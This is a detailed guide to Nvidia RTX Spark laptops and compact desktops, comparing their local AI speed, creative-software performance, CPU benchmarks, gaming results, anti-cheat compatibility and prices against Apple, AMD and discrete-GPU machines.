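Image generators depend more on arithmetic speed than language models do. A typical one starts with random noise and refines the whole picture in steps. In each step, the GPU applies the same weights to thousands of parts of the picture, so it does many calculations for each weight it reads from memory, as in prefill. Video generators do the same for many frames together.

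The N1X should therefore compare better with its rivals in image and video generation than in chat. The laptop's power limit should also slow these tasks more than it slows chat, particularly in video jobs that keep the GPU busy for many minutes. The large memory helps mainly by letting the laptop run models too large for an ordinary graphics card.

### Speed on battery

An RTX Spark laptop runs about as fast on battery as on mains power. A Tom's Guide reviewer tried to disprove this claim by Nvidia but found it was true (*I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same*). This agrees with the earlier results from Fouquin and Microsoft.

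Fouquin's programs included Blender and Cinebench, which render 3D scenes, so that result is indirect evidence about language models. But rendering puts a heavy load on the chip, so a laptop that can supply enough power for it should also have enough for decode.

The battery may not last long at that speed. Killian listed "mediocre battery life" among the HP's drawbacks, though he also found the laptop cool and quiet.

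### Compared with Apple, AMD and separate graphics

Most of the differences in text generation speed come from memory. The table gives the highest decode speed that each machine's memory allows without speculative decoding, for dense models compressed to a little under five bits per weight. Real speeds are lower, such as the 13.1 tokens per second that StorageReview measured.

| Chip or card | Memory bandwidth | 8 billion parameters (4.9GB) | Qwen3.8-27B (16.4GB) | Ripple-65B (38.8GB) |
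|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Spark | 273 GB/s (assumed) | 56 | 17 | 7 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ | 256 GB/s | 53 | 16 | 7 |
| Apple M5 Max, faster version | 614 GB/s | 127 | 37 | 16 |
| Desktop RTX 5070 with 12GB | 672 GB/s | 139 | 13 | 3 |

**Apple.** The faster M5 Max has 2.25 times the memory bandwidth of RTX Spark, an advantage for any model that fits in memory. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested four models on a 14-inch MacBook Pro with this chip and 128GB of memory. All four fitted comfortably, and they would also fit on a 128GB RTX Spark laptop, since the largest needs 84.7GB. One of them, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, is a mixture-of-experts model that takes up 69.6GB. It uses only 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token, so it reads about 5.7GB per token. At that rate, memory bandwidth limits it to about 108 tokens per second on the MacBook and 48 on RTX Spark.

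The M5 Pro is a closer rival. In June, before any laptops were on sale, HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* concluded that the faster chip would depend on the workload. Fouquin's prototype later trailed the M5 Pro in general benchmarks, but those are a poor guide to how fast the GPU runs a language model.

CPU speed matters when an agent uses other programs. In Tom's Guide's *I’m benchmarking Nvidia RTX Spark LIVE*, Apple's M5 Pro scored 42% higher than RTX Spark in the Geekbench 7 single-core CPU test and 26% higher in the multi-core test. A coding agent that spends much of its time compiling and testing software could finish sooner on the Mac, even if both machines generated text at the same speed.

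RTX Spark has only 7% more memory bandwidth than AMD's Ryzen AI Max+, so the two should feel similar in a chat. RTX Spark's N1X chip is faster at arithmetic, which helps with prefill, the step where the model processes the prompt. Tom's Hardware found a large prefill lead for GB10, and an RTX Spark laptop should keep some of that lead, but probably not all of it, because its power limit is lower. People who give a model long documents would notice the difference most.

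**Separate RTX graphics.** A graphics card is much faster than RTX Spark if the model fits in the card's memory. Qwen3.8-27B does not fit on a 12GB card, so part of it stays in the PC's ordinary memory. The table assumes that the card holds 11GB of the weights and the CPU handles the rest at 90 GB/s, which is typical of a PC with two channels of DDR5 memory. The CPU's part takes most of the time for each token, so RTX Spark is slightly faster than the 12GB card with Qwen and more than twice as fast with Ripple-65B.

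Gaming laptops differ in graphics memory and bandwidth, so the exact crossover point varies. In each case, the card should be faster with small models and much slower once much of the model no longer fits in its memory. Extra cache does not change this, because Qwen reads 16.4GB for every token and the caches hold only megabytes. According to Tom's Hardware, the desktop RTX 5070 has 48MB of fast cache, while GB10 has 24MB plus another 16MB shared by the whole chip.

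For the bigger models in its test, Hardware Corner compared the MacBook with an RTX Pro 6000, a very expensive card with 96GB of memory. It said this was the only single workstation card that could hold those models completely.

### Laptops with 24, 32 and 64GB

Fouquin's Surface prototype is one of the few tested machines with little memory. It had 24GB, according to Tom's Hardware. Fouquin tried the AI tests in the Phoronix benchmark suite but did not claim to be an AI specialist. Tests of a prototype under those conditions are weak evidence of how a finished 24GB laptop would perform.

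Results from other machines give a rough estimate of the laptops' speed. A 24GB laptop can hold Llama 3.1 8B and should run it at about 39 tokens per second, the speed measured on a DGX Spark. A 32GB laptop can hold Qwen3.8-27B and should run it at about 13 tokens per second. Both estimates assume that the smaller N1X has the same memory bandwidth as the larger one, which Nvidia has not confirmed. Prefill would be up to a sixth slower on the smaller chip at the same clock speed.

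The amount of memory a laptop reserves for graphics can limit the size of model that fits. Jon Peddie Research found that ASUS's recommended setting on the 64GB ProArt P16 reserves 31.8GB, about half the memory. Qwen3.8-27B takes 28.7GB in the 8-bit Q8_0 format, so it would fit with only about 3GB to spare for the conversation. Ripple-65B would not fit in the reserved memory, although the laptop has enough in total.

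The same half-and-half split on a 32GB laptop would leave about 16GB for graphics, slightly too little for Qwen3.8-27B even in Q4_K_M. If a model won't load or runs unexpectedly slowly, the cause may be this setting rather than the chip. Moving the slider towards graphics makes room for the model but leaves less memory for Windows and other programs.

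## How well do they handle creative work and everyday Windows programs?

RTX Spark laptops are fast at 3D rendering and other creative work that runs mainly on the GPU. They are weaker at tasks that use one CPU core at a time, including many steps in photo editing and office work. Adobe's main programs now have native Arm versions, though some are betas. People who depend on specialised software or plug-ins should check each one before they buy.

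### Adobe's native versions

According to Gibson, native versions of Photoshop and Premiere, Adobe's photo and video editors, were available only as betas on launch day. Adobe's Substance 3D programs, for designing and painting 3D models, were to follow. Walker describes the situation on November 18, when the desktops went on sale.

| Program | October 16 | November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop | Native beta | Camera Raw, the part that opens unprocessed photos, also native |
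| Premiere | Native beta | Better support for professional video formats |
| Illustrator | Not on Nvidia's native list | Native |
| InDesign (page layout) | Not on Nvidia's native list | Native |
| Substance 3D Painter | Promised | Native public beta, version 12.2 |

Photographers can now process raw files in Camera Raw without emulation. Premiere gained better support for raw video from Canon, Red and ARRI cameras, among other formats.

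Everyday software is less of a worry. Microsoft Office and the main web browsers have had native Arm versions for years, and Jon Peddie Research considers Windows on Arm mature for general-purpose computing.

### Which features TensorRT speeds up

TensorRT is Nvidia software that adapts a trained AI model to a particular GPU, for example by merging several small calculations into one. Walker lists five Adobe features that use it:

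- Enhance Speech in Premiere cleans up a recorded voice.
- Object Mask, also in Premiere, outlines a person or thing so that the editor can change it separately.
- Scene Edit Detection finds the cuts in a finished video.
- Auto Reframe crops a video to another shape, such as a vertical phone screen, and keeps the subject in view.
- The Remove Tool in Photoshop erases an object and fills the gap.

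All five are AI features, and TensorRT doesn't speed up ordinary Photoshop commands such as resizing a picture. In the autumn, Adobe previewed a new engine that would move much more of Photoshop's ordinary image processing to the GPU, including an interactive Gaussian blur. If released, it could help more users than the AI features do.

In June, Nvidia promised twice the AI and graphics performance in Adobe's programs, a figure that Tom's Guide had not yet been able to test. In a demonstration that month, a version of Premiere tuned for RTX Spark rendered a scene much faster than the standard version, according to Windows Central's *surface laptop ultra might be the best laptop ever made*. Adobe's tuning can clearly make a large difference, but this was a vendor's demonstration of two versions of Premiere, so it doesn't show how RTX Spark compares with other laptops.

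### Nvidia's two video claims

Walker writes that Premiere users can finish everyday H.264 videos more than 50% quicker. H.264 is the most common format for video online, so this would help nearly every editor. But even if the figure is correct, nobody can use it to choose between laptops, because Walker doesn't name the computer or the version of Premiere used for comparison, and "50% quicker" has two possible meanings. A ten-minute export would take five minutes if the time falls by half, or six minutes and 40 seconds if the speed rises by half.

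Nvidia also claims that the laptops can edit 8K 4:2:2 video "even when unplugged". An 8K frame has about 33 million pixels, four times as many as a 4K frame. 4:2:2 video stores the brightness of every pixel but the colour of only every second pixel in each row. Most consumer video stores half as much colour information, so 4:2:2 gives editors more to work with when correcting colours. It is also harder to decode, and many older GPUs leave the decoding to the CPU, which can make playback stutter.

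Nvidia's claim is credible because Blackwell GPUs have a dedicated circuit for decoding 4:2:2 video. But Nvidia doesn't specify a frame rate or a number of clips, and how useful the feature is depends on both. Playing two 8K clips at once takes twice as much decoding as playing one, and 60 frames per second takes twice as much as 30.

The words "even when unplugged" have better support, because Fouquin's and Microsoft's tests of the Surface found little or no slowdown on battery.

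### Why large 3D scenes need so much memory

To render a realistic 3D picture, a program follows rays of light as they bounce around the scene. A ray can hit almost anything, so the GPU needs quick access to all the shapes and textures, which are the images that cover the shapes' surfaces. One uncompressed texture of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels takes about 268MB at four bytes per pixel. About 45 of them would fill the 12GB of memory on a laptop RTX 5070, leaving no room for the shapes.

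When a graphics card runs out of memory, the 3D program Blender can keep part of the scene in the PC's main memory. The card then fetches that part over a much slower connection, which slows rendering. Some other programs stop with an error.

On an RTX Spark laptop with 128GB of memory, the GPU can use up to 96GB, according to TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026), which summarises the first German reviews. That is enough for about 360 of the same textures and just enough for the 90GB scenes that Nvidia advertises, with 32GB left for Windows and everything else. On a 64GB model, the GPU can use up to 48GB, still four times as much as the RTX 5070 laptop has.

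In October, Nvidia claimed only that the laptops can render a 90GB scene, and a single frame could take many minutes. Walker says the desktops can render scenes of more than 90GB "in real time". At 273 GB/s, the chip takes a third of a second to read 90GB. At film's 24 frames per second, it can read at most about 11GB per frame. Real-time rendering is therefore possible only if each frame needs a small part of the scene, as it may when the camera looks into one room of a large building.

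The laptops' memory bandwidth may be slightly higher than 273 GB/s. Creative Bloq's *ASUS ProArt P14 (2026, RTX Spark) review* lists the laptop's memory at 9,400 million transfers per second, which would give 301 GB/s on a 256-bit connection. If other RTX Spark laptops have the same memory, the speed limits for language models would rise by about 10%.

### What Ray Reconstruction does in Blender 5.3

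Cycles, Blender's realistic renderer, works out the colour of each pixel by averaging the light from many randomly chosen paths. With only a few paths per pixel, the picture is grainy. Halving the grain takes about four times as many paths, so a clean picture can take a long time to render.

This is a nuisance in the viewport, the window where the artist works. Each time the artist moves the camera or a lamp, Cycles restarts its averaging and the preview turns grainy for a while. Ray Reconstruction, part of Nvidia's DLSS software, uses an AI model to predict the clean picture from the grainy one. Walker says the result is close to final quality and appears in real time.

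An artist can therefore judge lighting and materials while moving things around. The preview is predicted from a few light paths and can get fine details wrong, so important shots are worth checking with a full render. Blender 5.3 adds the feature to the viewport, so it saves time during design rather than during the final render. The feature also needs a recent Nvidia driver.

### How fast is the processor?

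Processor tests usually give two scores, one for a single core and one for all the cores together. Compiling a large program can use many cores at once. Opening a program, running a web page's code and many Photoshop commands depend mostly on the speed of one core.

In August, test results for both versions of the N1X appeared in Geekbench 7's public database. Notebookcheck recorded them before they disappeared. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Leak Shows 20 Core Model* compared them with Apple's M4 Max, which is a generation older than the M5 Max.

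| Chip | CPU cores | Single-core score | Multi-core score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger N1X | 20 | 2,570 | 23,126 |
| Smaller N1X | 18 | 2,541 | 21,776 |
| Apple M4 Max | 14 | 3,404 | 25,957 |

The larger N1X scored about 25% lower than the M4 Max on one core but only 11% lower on all cores, because it has more cores, which partly offsets their slower speed. The test machines were engineering samples on Windows' Balanced power setting, so a finished laptop could do slightly better. In Tom's Guide's Geekbench results, the N1X also trails Apple's newer M5 Pro by more on one core than on all cores.

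In leaked scores, the smaller N1X was only 1% slower than the larger chip on one core and 6% slower on all cores, so its main disadvantage is the GPU.

Reviewers of the finished laptops agree that single-core speed is a weakness. Chiappetta lists low single-thread scores among the platform's drawbacks, though he calls the multi-core performance solid. Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, says low single-core performance and mediocre battery life hold back the Surface. The German site ComputerBase tested the N1X against Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite, another Arm chip for Windows laptops. TweakPC reports that the N1X clearly lost on single-core speed and attributes this to its CPU cores, which are two to three generations old. In tests that use the whole CPU, such as compressing files with 7-Zip, the N1X placed in the upper middle of the field.

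In a leaked run of Cinebench 2026, which renders a 3D scene on the CPU, an RTX Spark sample scored 540 points on one core and 5,771 on all cores. Notebookcheck found the result respectable. The sample was set to allow 80 watts for sustained work and 95 watts for short bursts, which may have raised the scores.

Paying more for a Mac hardly changes its single-core speed. In an older version of Geekbench, Notebookcheck measured 4,195 points for a MacBook Air with the ordinary M5 and 4,335 for a MacBook Pro with the M5 Max. A MacBook Air costs far less than any RTX Spark laptop and should comfortably beat all of them at tasks that use one core. An RTX Spark laptop will be fast enough for someone who mostly browses and writes, but it is poor value for them at $2,600.

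### What emulation costs

The best available figure for how much emulation slows a program is Nvidia's for Illustrator, which puts the gap between the native and emulated versions on RTX Spark at up to 30%. A task that takes 10 seconds in the native version would therefore take up to 13 seconds under emulation. The native version is also optimised for RTX Spark, so emulation may not account for the whole gap.

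Emulation adds to the N1X's single-core weakness. In Tom's Guide's single-core test, an M5 Pro was 42% faster with both computers running native programs. If emulation made a task with that gap take 30% longer on the N1X, the M5 Pro would be about 85% faster. GPU work does not need emulation, so a program that spends nearly all its time on the GPU should slow down much less.

Microsoft adapted its Prism emulator to the N1X, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft announces the Surface Laptop Ultra powered by NVIDIA RTX SPARK* (2026). Prism supports AVX and AVX2, two sets of x86 instructions that process several numbers at once. Many video, photo and music programs use these instructions, and some won't start without them. Supporting them therefore lets more programs run, though not necessarily fast.

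### What may not work at all

Prism cannot emulate drivers, so an audio interface, a screen calibrator or an old printer that needs its own driver will work only if the manufacturer has made an Arm version. Many common devices need only the drivers that come with Windows.

Plug-ins can also cause trouble, because a native program generally needs native plug-ins. An editor who relies on one old x86 plug-in may have to run the whole program under emulation or find a replacement. Some suppliers are ready. For example, Walker says Premiere can use the RTX Spark GPU for Film Impact's transitions and effects.

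Plug-ins that use an Nvidia GPU may be slower to arrive. As Timm points out, anyone who wanted an Nvidia GPU in a Windows PC previously had to pair it with an Intel or AMD processor. Developers of these plug-ins therefore had little reason to make a version for Windows on Arm until 2026.

Creative Bloq lists app compatibility as a weakness of the ProArt P14 and says some programs need updates, which its reviewer considers normal for a new platform. The only compatibility drawback Chiappetta lists involves anti-cheat software, which affects games.

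Professionals should check whether every program, plug-in and device they use has official Windows on Arm support. Emulation is often good enough for a small tool they open once a week, but it is riskier for the program they work in all day.

### Screens for photo and video work

The two ASUS ProArt laptops have OLED screens that suit colour work. Creative Bloq measured the P14's screen at 97% of DCI-P3, the range of colours used in digital cinema, and 94% of Adobe RGB, which photographers often use for print. The screen's brightness reached 460 nits.

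Jon Peddie Research called the larger P16's screen gorgeous but found its brightness control awkward. OLED screens can flicker when dimmed, and ASUS's remedy is to keep the Windows brightness above 60% and dim the screen in the MyASUS app. The reviewer saw no flicker that way. However, the brightness keys still change the Windows setting, so dimming the screen with them can cause flicker.

### Compared with a MacBook Pro

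Apple performs better on CPU tasks and Nvidia on graphics, according to Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark*. The better choice for creative work therefore depends on whether a program uses the CPU or the GPU more.

TweakPC reports that RTX Spark rendered 20% faster in Blender than Apple's M6. Blender's renderer mainly uses the GPU, and Apple's Pro and Max chips have much larger GPUs than its ordinary ones, so a lead over an ordinary M6 would not mean that RTX Spark beats the most expensive MacBook Pros. RTX Spark has a bigger lead over AMD in AI image generation. In one test, it had seven times the output of a Ryzen AI Max+ 395, though the two machines used different software.

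The Mac looks stronger than RTX Spark in photo and video editing. Notebookcheck ran PugetBench, which times real tasks inside the programs, on MacBook Pros with the M5 Pro and M5 Max. In Photoshop, Premiere, Lightroom Classic and DaVinci Resolve, both chips clearly beat laptops with an RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest laptop GPU. RTX Spark wasn't in that test, but it has a much smaller GPU than the RTX 5090 and slow CPU cores, so it would probably have lost. Adobe's tuning for RTX Spark may have narrowed the gap since then.

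Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* product page advertises up to 5.1 times the frame rate of a MacBook Pro in Unreal Engine 5, a program for building games and 3D scenes, but that figure includes frames that DLSS generates with AI between the ones the GPU renders. If DLSS added three generated frames for each rendered one, the Surface would be rendering only about 1.3 times as many frames as the Mac. Generated frames make a preview look smoother but don't shorten a final render.

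Reviewers of the Surface Laptop Ultra mostly put it behind the MacBook Pro. Barr (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, was the most enthusiastic, calling it Microsoft's best laptop yet and well suited to encoding and rendering away from a desk. Hardawar (2026), in *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, found it the most powerful Surface so far but still behind Apple. TechRadar's *Surface Laptop Ultra review* recommended it only to creative professionals who need a lot of graphics power and also use many local AI tools. The reviewer considered it a waste of money for anyone else, partly because its battery life was far shorter than the MacBook Pro's.

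## How well do they play games, and what do AI game characters add?

RTX Spark laptops can run demanding new games, but in reviews they often stayed below 60 frames per second. Their graphics are roughly as fast as a laptop RTX 5070, which gamers can get in cheaper machines. Some big online games, including Call of Duty, don't support the chip yet.

### What reviewers measured

Two German sites published detailed game tests on October 15. Timm tested the ASUS ProArt P16 for ComputerBase, and Hardwareluxx tested the Surface Laptop Ultra. TweakPC summarises both tests. The table also includes two older DGX Spark results from Tom's Hardware's *As expected, Nvidia's $3,999 mini AI supercomputer tested in gaming* (2025).

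| Machine | Game | Conditions | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProArt P16 | Gears of War: E-Day | Settings not listed | Up to 20% slower than a laptop RTX 5070 | ComputerBase |
| ProArt P16 | Cyberpunk 2077 | 4K, 30.5GB of memory for graphics | Faster than two laptop GPUs with 8GB | ComputerBase |
| Surface | 007 First Light | 8GB for graphics | 34.5 fps | Hardwareluxx |
| Surface | 007 First Light | 62.5GB for graphics | 60.1 fps | Hardwareluxx |
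| DGX Spark | Cyberpunk 2077 | 1080p, medium settings | About 50 fps | A user |
| DGX Spark | Cyberpunk 2077 | 1080p, high settings, ray tracing, DLSS 4 with generated frames | Over 175 fps | Nvidia |

Hardwareluxx also compared the Surface with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 in four games: 007 First Light, Control Resonant, Cyberpunk 2077 and Gears of War: E-Day. The Surface won three of them and was about 15% faster on average, but it didn't average 60 frames per second in any. So the 60.1 in the table must come from a separate run with different settings or more graphics memory.

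007 First Light ran out of graphics memory at 8GB, and giving the GPU more raised the frame rate by 74%. A 24GB laptop that reserves half its memory for graphics would give the GPU 12GB, but that would leave only 12GB for Windows and the rest of the game. Hardwareluxx's higher setting of 62.5GB is possible only on a 128GB machine, though the game may well need far less.

ComputerBase's Cyberpunk result is less impressive than it looks. The rival GPUs lost because 4K filled their 8GB of memory, and TweakPC suspects they would have won with more memory. At 1440p, a more realistic resolution for a laptop of this speed, games need less memory, so RTX Spark's advantage shrinks.

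### Compared with RTX 5060 and 5070 laptops

"As fast as an RTX 5070 laptop" is an imprecise claim, because laptop makers give the same GPU different amounts of power and cooling. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Laptop vs NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5060 Laptop* lists maximum clock speeds from 1,425 to 2,347 MHz for the laptop RTX 5070, a 65% difference. RTX Spark could be faster than a thin, quiet RTX 5070 laptop but clearly slower than a thick one with large fans.

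The comparison also applies only to the larger N1X. The two $2,599.99 laptops have the smaller version. If their frame rates fall in proportion to core count, they will probably be closer to the RTX 5060, the next model down. Gaming laptops at that price usually have an RTX 5070 Ti, which is faster than all of these.

For people who play away from a desk, RTX Spark's steady speed on battery is an advantage over many gaming laptops.

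### Which frames count

One of the two ways DLSS raises frame rates is upscaling, in which the GPU renders each frame at a lower resolution and an AI model fills in the missing detail. In Performance mode, a 1440p picture starts out at 720p, so the GPU renders only a quarter of the pixels. The result can lose some fine detail, but every frame still comes from the game.

Frame generation uses an AI model to compare two rendered frames and create one or more to go between them. This makes motion look smoother, but the game doesn't react faster to the mouse or controller, because only rendered frames reflect what the player has done. It can even react slightly later, since the GPU has to hold back a finished frame while it displays the generated ones that come before it.

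*Phantom Blade Zero*, an action game released on October 28, supports up to 6x frame generation on RTX Spark, according to Rastogi. At 6x, the GPU renders one frame and AI generates the next five. The table breaks down a display rate of 100 frames per second at each setting.

| Frame generation | Rendered frames per second | Time between rendered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 100 | 10 milliseconds |
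| 2x | 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 4x | 25 | 40 milliseconds |
| 6x | 17 | 60 milliseconds |

All four would look similar on a frame counter, but a fast shooter would feel sluggish at 6x. Notebookcheck recommends turning on Multi Frame Generation, the version that adds several frames at a time, only when a game already runs at more than 50 frames per second. Only the first row comfortably meets that standard, and the second is borderline.

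Nvidia reported 175 frames per second for Cyberpunk on the DGX Spark. If it used 4x, the highest setting in DLSS 4, the GPU rendered only about 44 of those frames. That is close to the user's 50, although Nvidia used heavier graphics settings and a different emulator, and upscaling would have made each frame easier to render.

Nvidia claims that RTX Spark plays games at 1440p and over 100 frames per second, and Tom's Guide reports that the company repeated this at the Gamescom trade fair in August. With DLSS on, the claim could describe an excellent gaming laptop or a mediocre one, depending on how many of the frames DLSS generates.

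A newer option, Dynamic Multi Frame Generation, makes frame counters even less useful. It changes the multiplier during play to hit a target frame rate, so the counter can stay at 100 while the number of rendered frames falls. Buyers can compare reviews more fairly by using results with frame generation off, or at least with the same multiplier. Nvidia also uses 6x to advertise its fastest laptop GPU, the RTX 5090, on its *GeForce RTX* product page.

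### Why the speed doesn't match the core count

The larger N1X has 6,144 CUDA cores, a third more than the 4,608 in a laptop RTX 5070, but three other factors limit its performance in games.

The N1X's CPU and GPU share 45 to 80 watts. In a gaming laptop, an RTX 5070 alone can use up to about 100 watts, and the CPU has its own power allowance. The N1X has more GPU cores than the laptop RTX 5070, but its tighter power limit means it has to run them at lower clock speeds, especially in games that also keep the CPU busy.

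A game constantly reads textures from memory and writes parts of the picture to it. The laptop RTX 5070 has 384 GB/s of memory bandwidth, while the N1X has about 273 GB/s, which its GPU shares with the CPU. Higher resolutions and more detailed textures generally need more bandwidth.

Before the GPU can draw a frame, the CPU has to work out where each character stands, what has collided, and which objects are in view. Much of this work depends on the speed of one or two cores, which is the N1X's weak point. TweakPC attributes the 20% deficit in Gears of War to this weakness, saying the CPU couldn't supply the GPU with work fast enough.

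Most PC games are built for x86, so they need emulation, which adds to the CPU's work. To reach 60 frames per second, the CPU must finish its work on each frame in 16.7 milliseconds. If emulation makes 16.7 milliseconds of work take 30% longer, the game can't exceed 46 frames per second, however fast the GPU is. The 30% is Nvidia's maximum slowdown for Illustrator, and games may slow down more or less than that.

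Lowering the resolution or turning on upscaling barely helps in such a game, because neither gives the CPU much less to do. Frame generation raises the displayed frame rate because the CPU doesn't have to prepare the extra frames. But the CPU prepares the other frames no faster, so this chip's main weakness in games remains.

### Why the reviewers disagree

Tom's Hardware concluded that gaming isn't one of RTX Spark's strengths, but TechRadar's *After more than a week of living and breathing Nvidia’s RTX Spark* lists it as one. Tom's Hardware tested the top version of the Surface, so a cut-down chip can't explain its less favorable conclusion.

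The reviewers seem to judge the chip by different standards. TechRadar's reviewer was impressed by how much power fits into "such a tiny space" and compared the design with Apple's M-series chips, which also combine a CPU and GPU. RTX Spark does well by that standard, as it outperforms AMD's combined chip. Tom's Hardware compared the chip's gaming performance with its local AI performance, where its large memory gives it a much clearer advantage.

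Price matters more than size to someone choosing a laptop mainly for games, and the reviews mostly advise these buyers against RTX Spark. Windows Central's *The Surface Laptop Ultra's RTX GPU has the power to game* found the Surface fast enough but doesn't recommend it to PC gamers. TweakPC reports that conventional laptops with a separate GPU are clearly better value. Hardawar (2026), in *ASUS ProArt P16 review*, considered that laptop suitable only for AI fanatics. RTX Spark makes sense for people who need it for other work and also want to play games.

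### Which online games work?

Anti-cheat software often includes a driver that runs deep inside Windows, so it needs its own Arm version. Even that may not be enough, because on earlier Arm laptops developers also had to approve the anti-cheat software separately for each game, according to Timm's *Anti-Cheat-Technologien*.

| Anti-cheat system | Games named for RTX Spark | What the companies announced |
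|---|---|---|
| Vanguard (Riot Games) | League of Legends, Valorant | Coming to the platform, announced in June |
| Javelin (Electronic Arts) | Apex Legends, Battlefield 6, EA Sports FC 26 | Support announced in August |
| Easy Anti-Cheat (Epic Games) | ARC Raiders, The Finals | Support announced in August |
| BattlEye | Varies | Arm support, but each game may need approval |
| Krafton's own system | PUBG: Battlegrounds | Coming to the platform, announced in June |
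| Ricochet (Activision) | Call of Duty | 2027 |

Electronic Arts made the most specific promise. Timm reported in August that EA's Javelin anti-cheat would work in Apex Legends and thought the approval might be limited to that game. On the same day, *RTX Spark laptops will launch with support for EA's Javelin Anticheat* (Andreadis, 2026) reported that Battlefield 6 and EA Sports FC 26 would be ready when the laptops launched. These reports cover three of EA's biggest online games, but not every game that uses Javelin.

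Embark Studios promised to bring its shooters ARC Raiders and The Finals to RTX Spark, and Ubisoft promised the city-building game Anno 117: Pax Romana. They are among 22 publishers that agreed to prepare games for the platform. Andreadis (2026), in *ARC Raiders, THE FINALS, and Ubisoft game support confirmed for RTX Spark*, described this as day-one support. Support for Anno doesn't guarantee that Ubisoft's competitive shooters will run, since those have much stricter anti-cheat requirements.

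Call of Duty is the most important game missing from RTX Spark. Microsoft, which owns the series, announced on October 7 that the game and its anti-cheat software would support Arm in 2027. Devine (2026), in *Call of Duty will be on RTX Spark at some point*, considers this a big step for Windows on Arm, but anyone who plays it regularly should wait to buy until it works.

Compatibility is less of a concern for games without anti-cheat. Microsoft's June list of compatible games included Alan Wake 2 and Pragmata, and Schilling's *Spielen auf RTX Spark* puts the number of games supported at launch in the hundreds. Nvidia has since added RTX Spark support to *Portal with RTX* and a demo of *Half-Life 2 RTX*, two older games with rebuilt lighting.

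Chiappetta still found some anti-cheat incompatibility the day before the laptops went on sale, so the promises made in August don't guarantee that a game runs in December. Players should check their own games before buying.

### AI game characters

Computer-controlled characters normally follow fixed rules and speak recorded lines. Nvidia's ACE software lets developers add characters that use AI models to understand speech and decide what to do. In January 2025, Nvidia and the South Korean publisher Krafton announced one such character, PUBG Ally, a teammate for PUBG: Battlegrounds that can talk with the player, share equipment and fight. Microsoft lists PUBG among the games for RTX Spark, but support for the game doesn't necessarily include Ally.

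A player might ask an AI teammate to find ammunition. A speech-recognition model turns the request into text, and the game adds a short description of the situation, such as what is nearby and the teammate's health. A small language model then chooses from the actions the game allows and writes a reply. Ordinary game code walks the character to the ammunition, while a speech model reads the reply aloud.

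An AI game character works much like an agent using tools on a PC. The language model makes occasional decisions, but it is too slow to control every step or aim a weapon, so game code has to handle anything that changes from frame to frame.

These models can run on the player's GPU or in a data centre. On the GPU, they compete with the game for memory and bandwidth. The table shows the estimated load from the language model alone on RTX Spark, assuming about 4.85 bits per weight, 273 GB/s of bandwidth and a reply of 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words.

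| Model size | Memory for weights | Reading the weights for one token | For a 20-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.3GB | 1 millisecond | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 billion | 1.2GB | 4 milliseconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 8 billion | 4.9GB | 18 milliseconds | 0.36 seconds |

At 60 frames per second, each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and an 8-billion-parameter model would occupy the memory for longer than that to produce a single token. If the model generated its reply as fast as possible, the game could stutter noticeably. Spreading the work over the five or six seconds it takes to speak 15 words would reduce the load to about 6 or 7% of the memory bandwidth, but the character would have to start speaking before the reply was complete.

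The model also has to process the description of the situation. For 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations, which would occupy the entire GPU for 0.16 seconds in 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly ten frames at 60 frames per second. Shorter descriptions, smaller models and four-bit arithmetic would all reduce this time, while the speech models would add to it.

RTX Spark's large memory is an advantage for running AI game characters. A 4.9GB model would fill more than half of an 8GB graphics card's memory, but very little of a 64GB laptop's. The modest memory bandwidth is a disadvantage, because the character and the game both need it at once. The Nvidia App setting that favours a game over a background agent may not help, since the character's model is part of the game. For now, small models that give short replies suit these laptops best.

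## What do the compact desktops of November 2026 add?

The compact desktops run the N1X chip at up to 140 watts, compared with 80 in a laptop. The extra power makes image generation noticeably faster, but it shouldn't speed up chat much, because memory bandwidth limits chat speed. The desktops can also be left running while their owner is out. They are expensive. In Germany, MSI charges €4,599 for its 64GB model and €7,999 for the 128GB one.

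Three desktops went on sale on November 18: the ASUS ProArt GR1X, the MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ and one from Dell. Walker lists Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box and models from Acer, Gigabyte and HP as coming soon. Dell also sells the Dell Pro Precision, a Linux desktop with the related GB10 chip, so buyers should check which of the two Dell desktops they are ordering.

Both machines that reviewers have covered in detail are tiny. The ASUS measures 150 by 150 by 51 millimetres, or a little over a litre, according to Notebookcheck's *ProArt GR1X* (2026). The MSI takes up 1.3 litres. Chiappetta (2026) praised its sleek, premium case in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ Review*.

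### What they cost

Timm gives MSI's German prices, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+* (2026) gives the British ones. In Poland, the 128GB model costs about 40,000 złoty, according to PurePC's *Test komputera MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ z procesorem NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X* (2026).

| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 64GB memory (1TB storage in Germany) | €4,599 | £4,099 |
| 128GB memory (4TB storage in Germany) | €7,999 | £6,999 |

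European prices include VAT, while American ones leave out sales tax. Without Germany's 19% VAT, the two models would cost about €3,865 and €6,722.

MSI charges €3,400 more for an extra 64GB of memory and 3TB of storage. At Microsoft's upgrade prices for its Surface laptop, the same additions would cost about $3,900 before tax, so MSI's price gap is large but not unusual for 2026.

Buyers of the 64GB model can add storage later. Timm found the drive easy to reach from the underside, behind four screws, but a seal covers one of them, and it is worth asking MSI whether breaking the seal affects the warranty. The slot takes only short M.2 2242 drives, and the largest on sale hold 4TB. Buyers have to choose the right amount of memory at the start, as with the Surface, because manufacturers solder this kind of memory to the board.

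### Is a desktop really 15% faster?

According to Timm, the only real difference between the desktop and laptop N1X is the desktop's higher power limit. Nvidia says the extra power makes the chip up to 15% faster. It permits only the larger version of the chip in desktops, so no desktop has the cut-down GPU.

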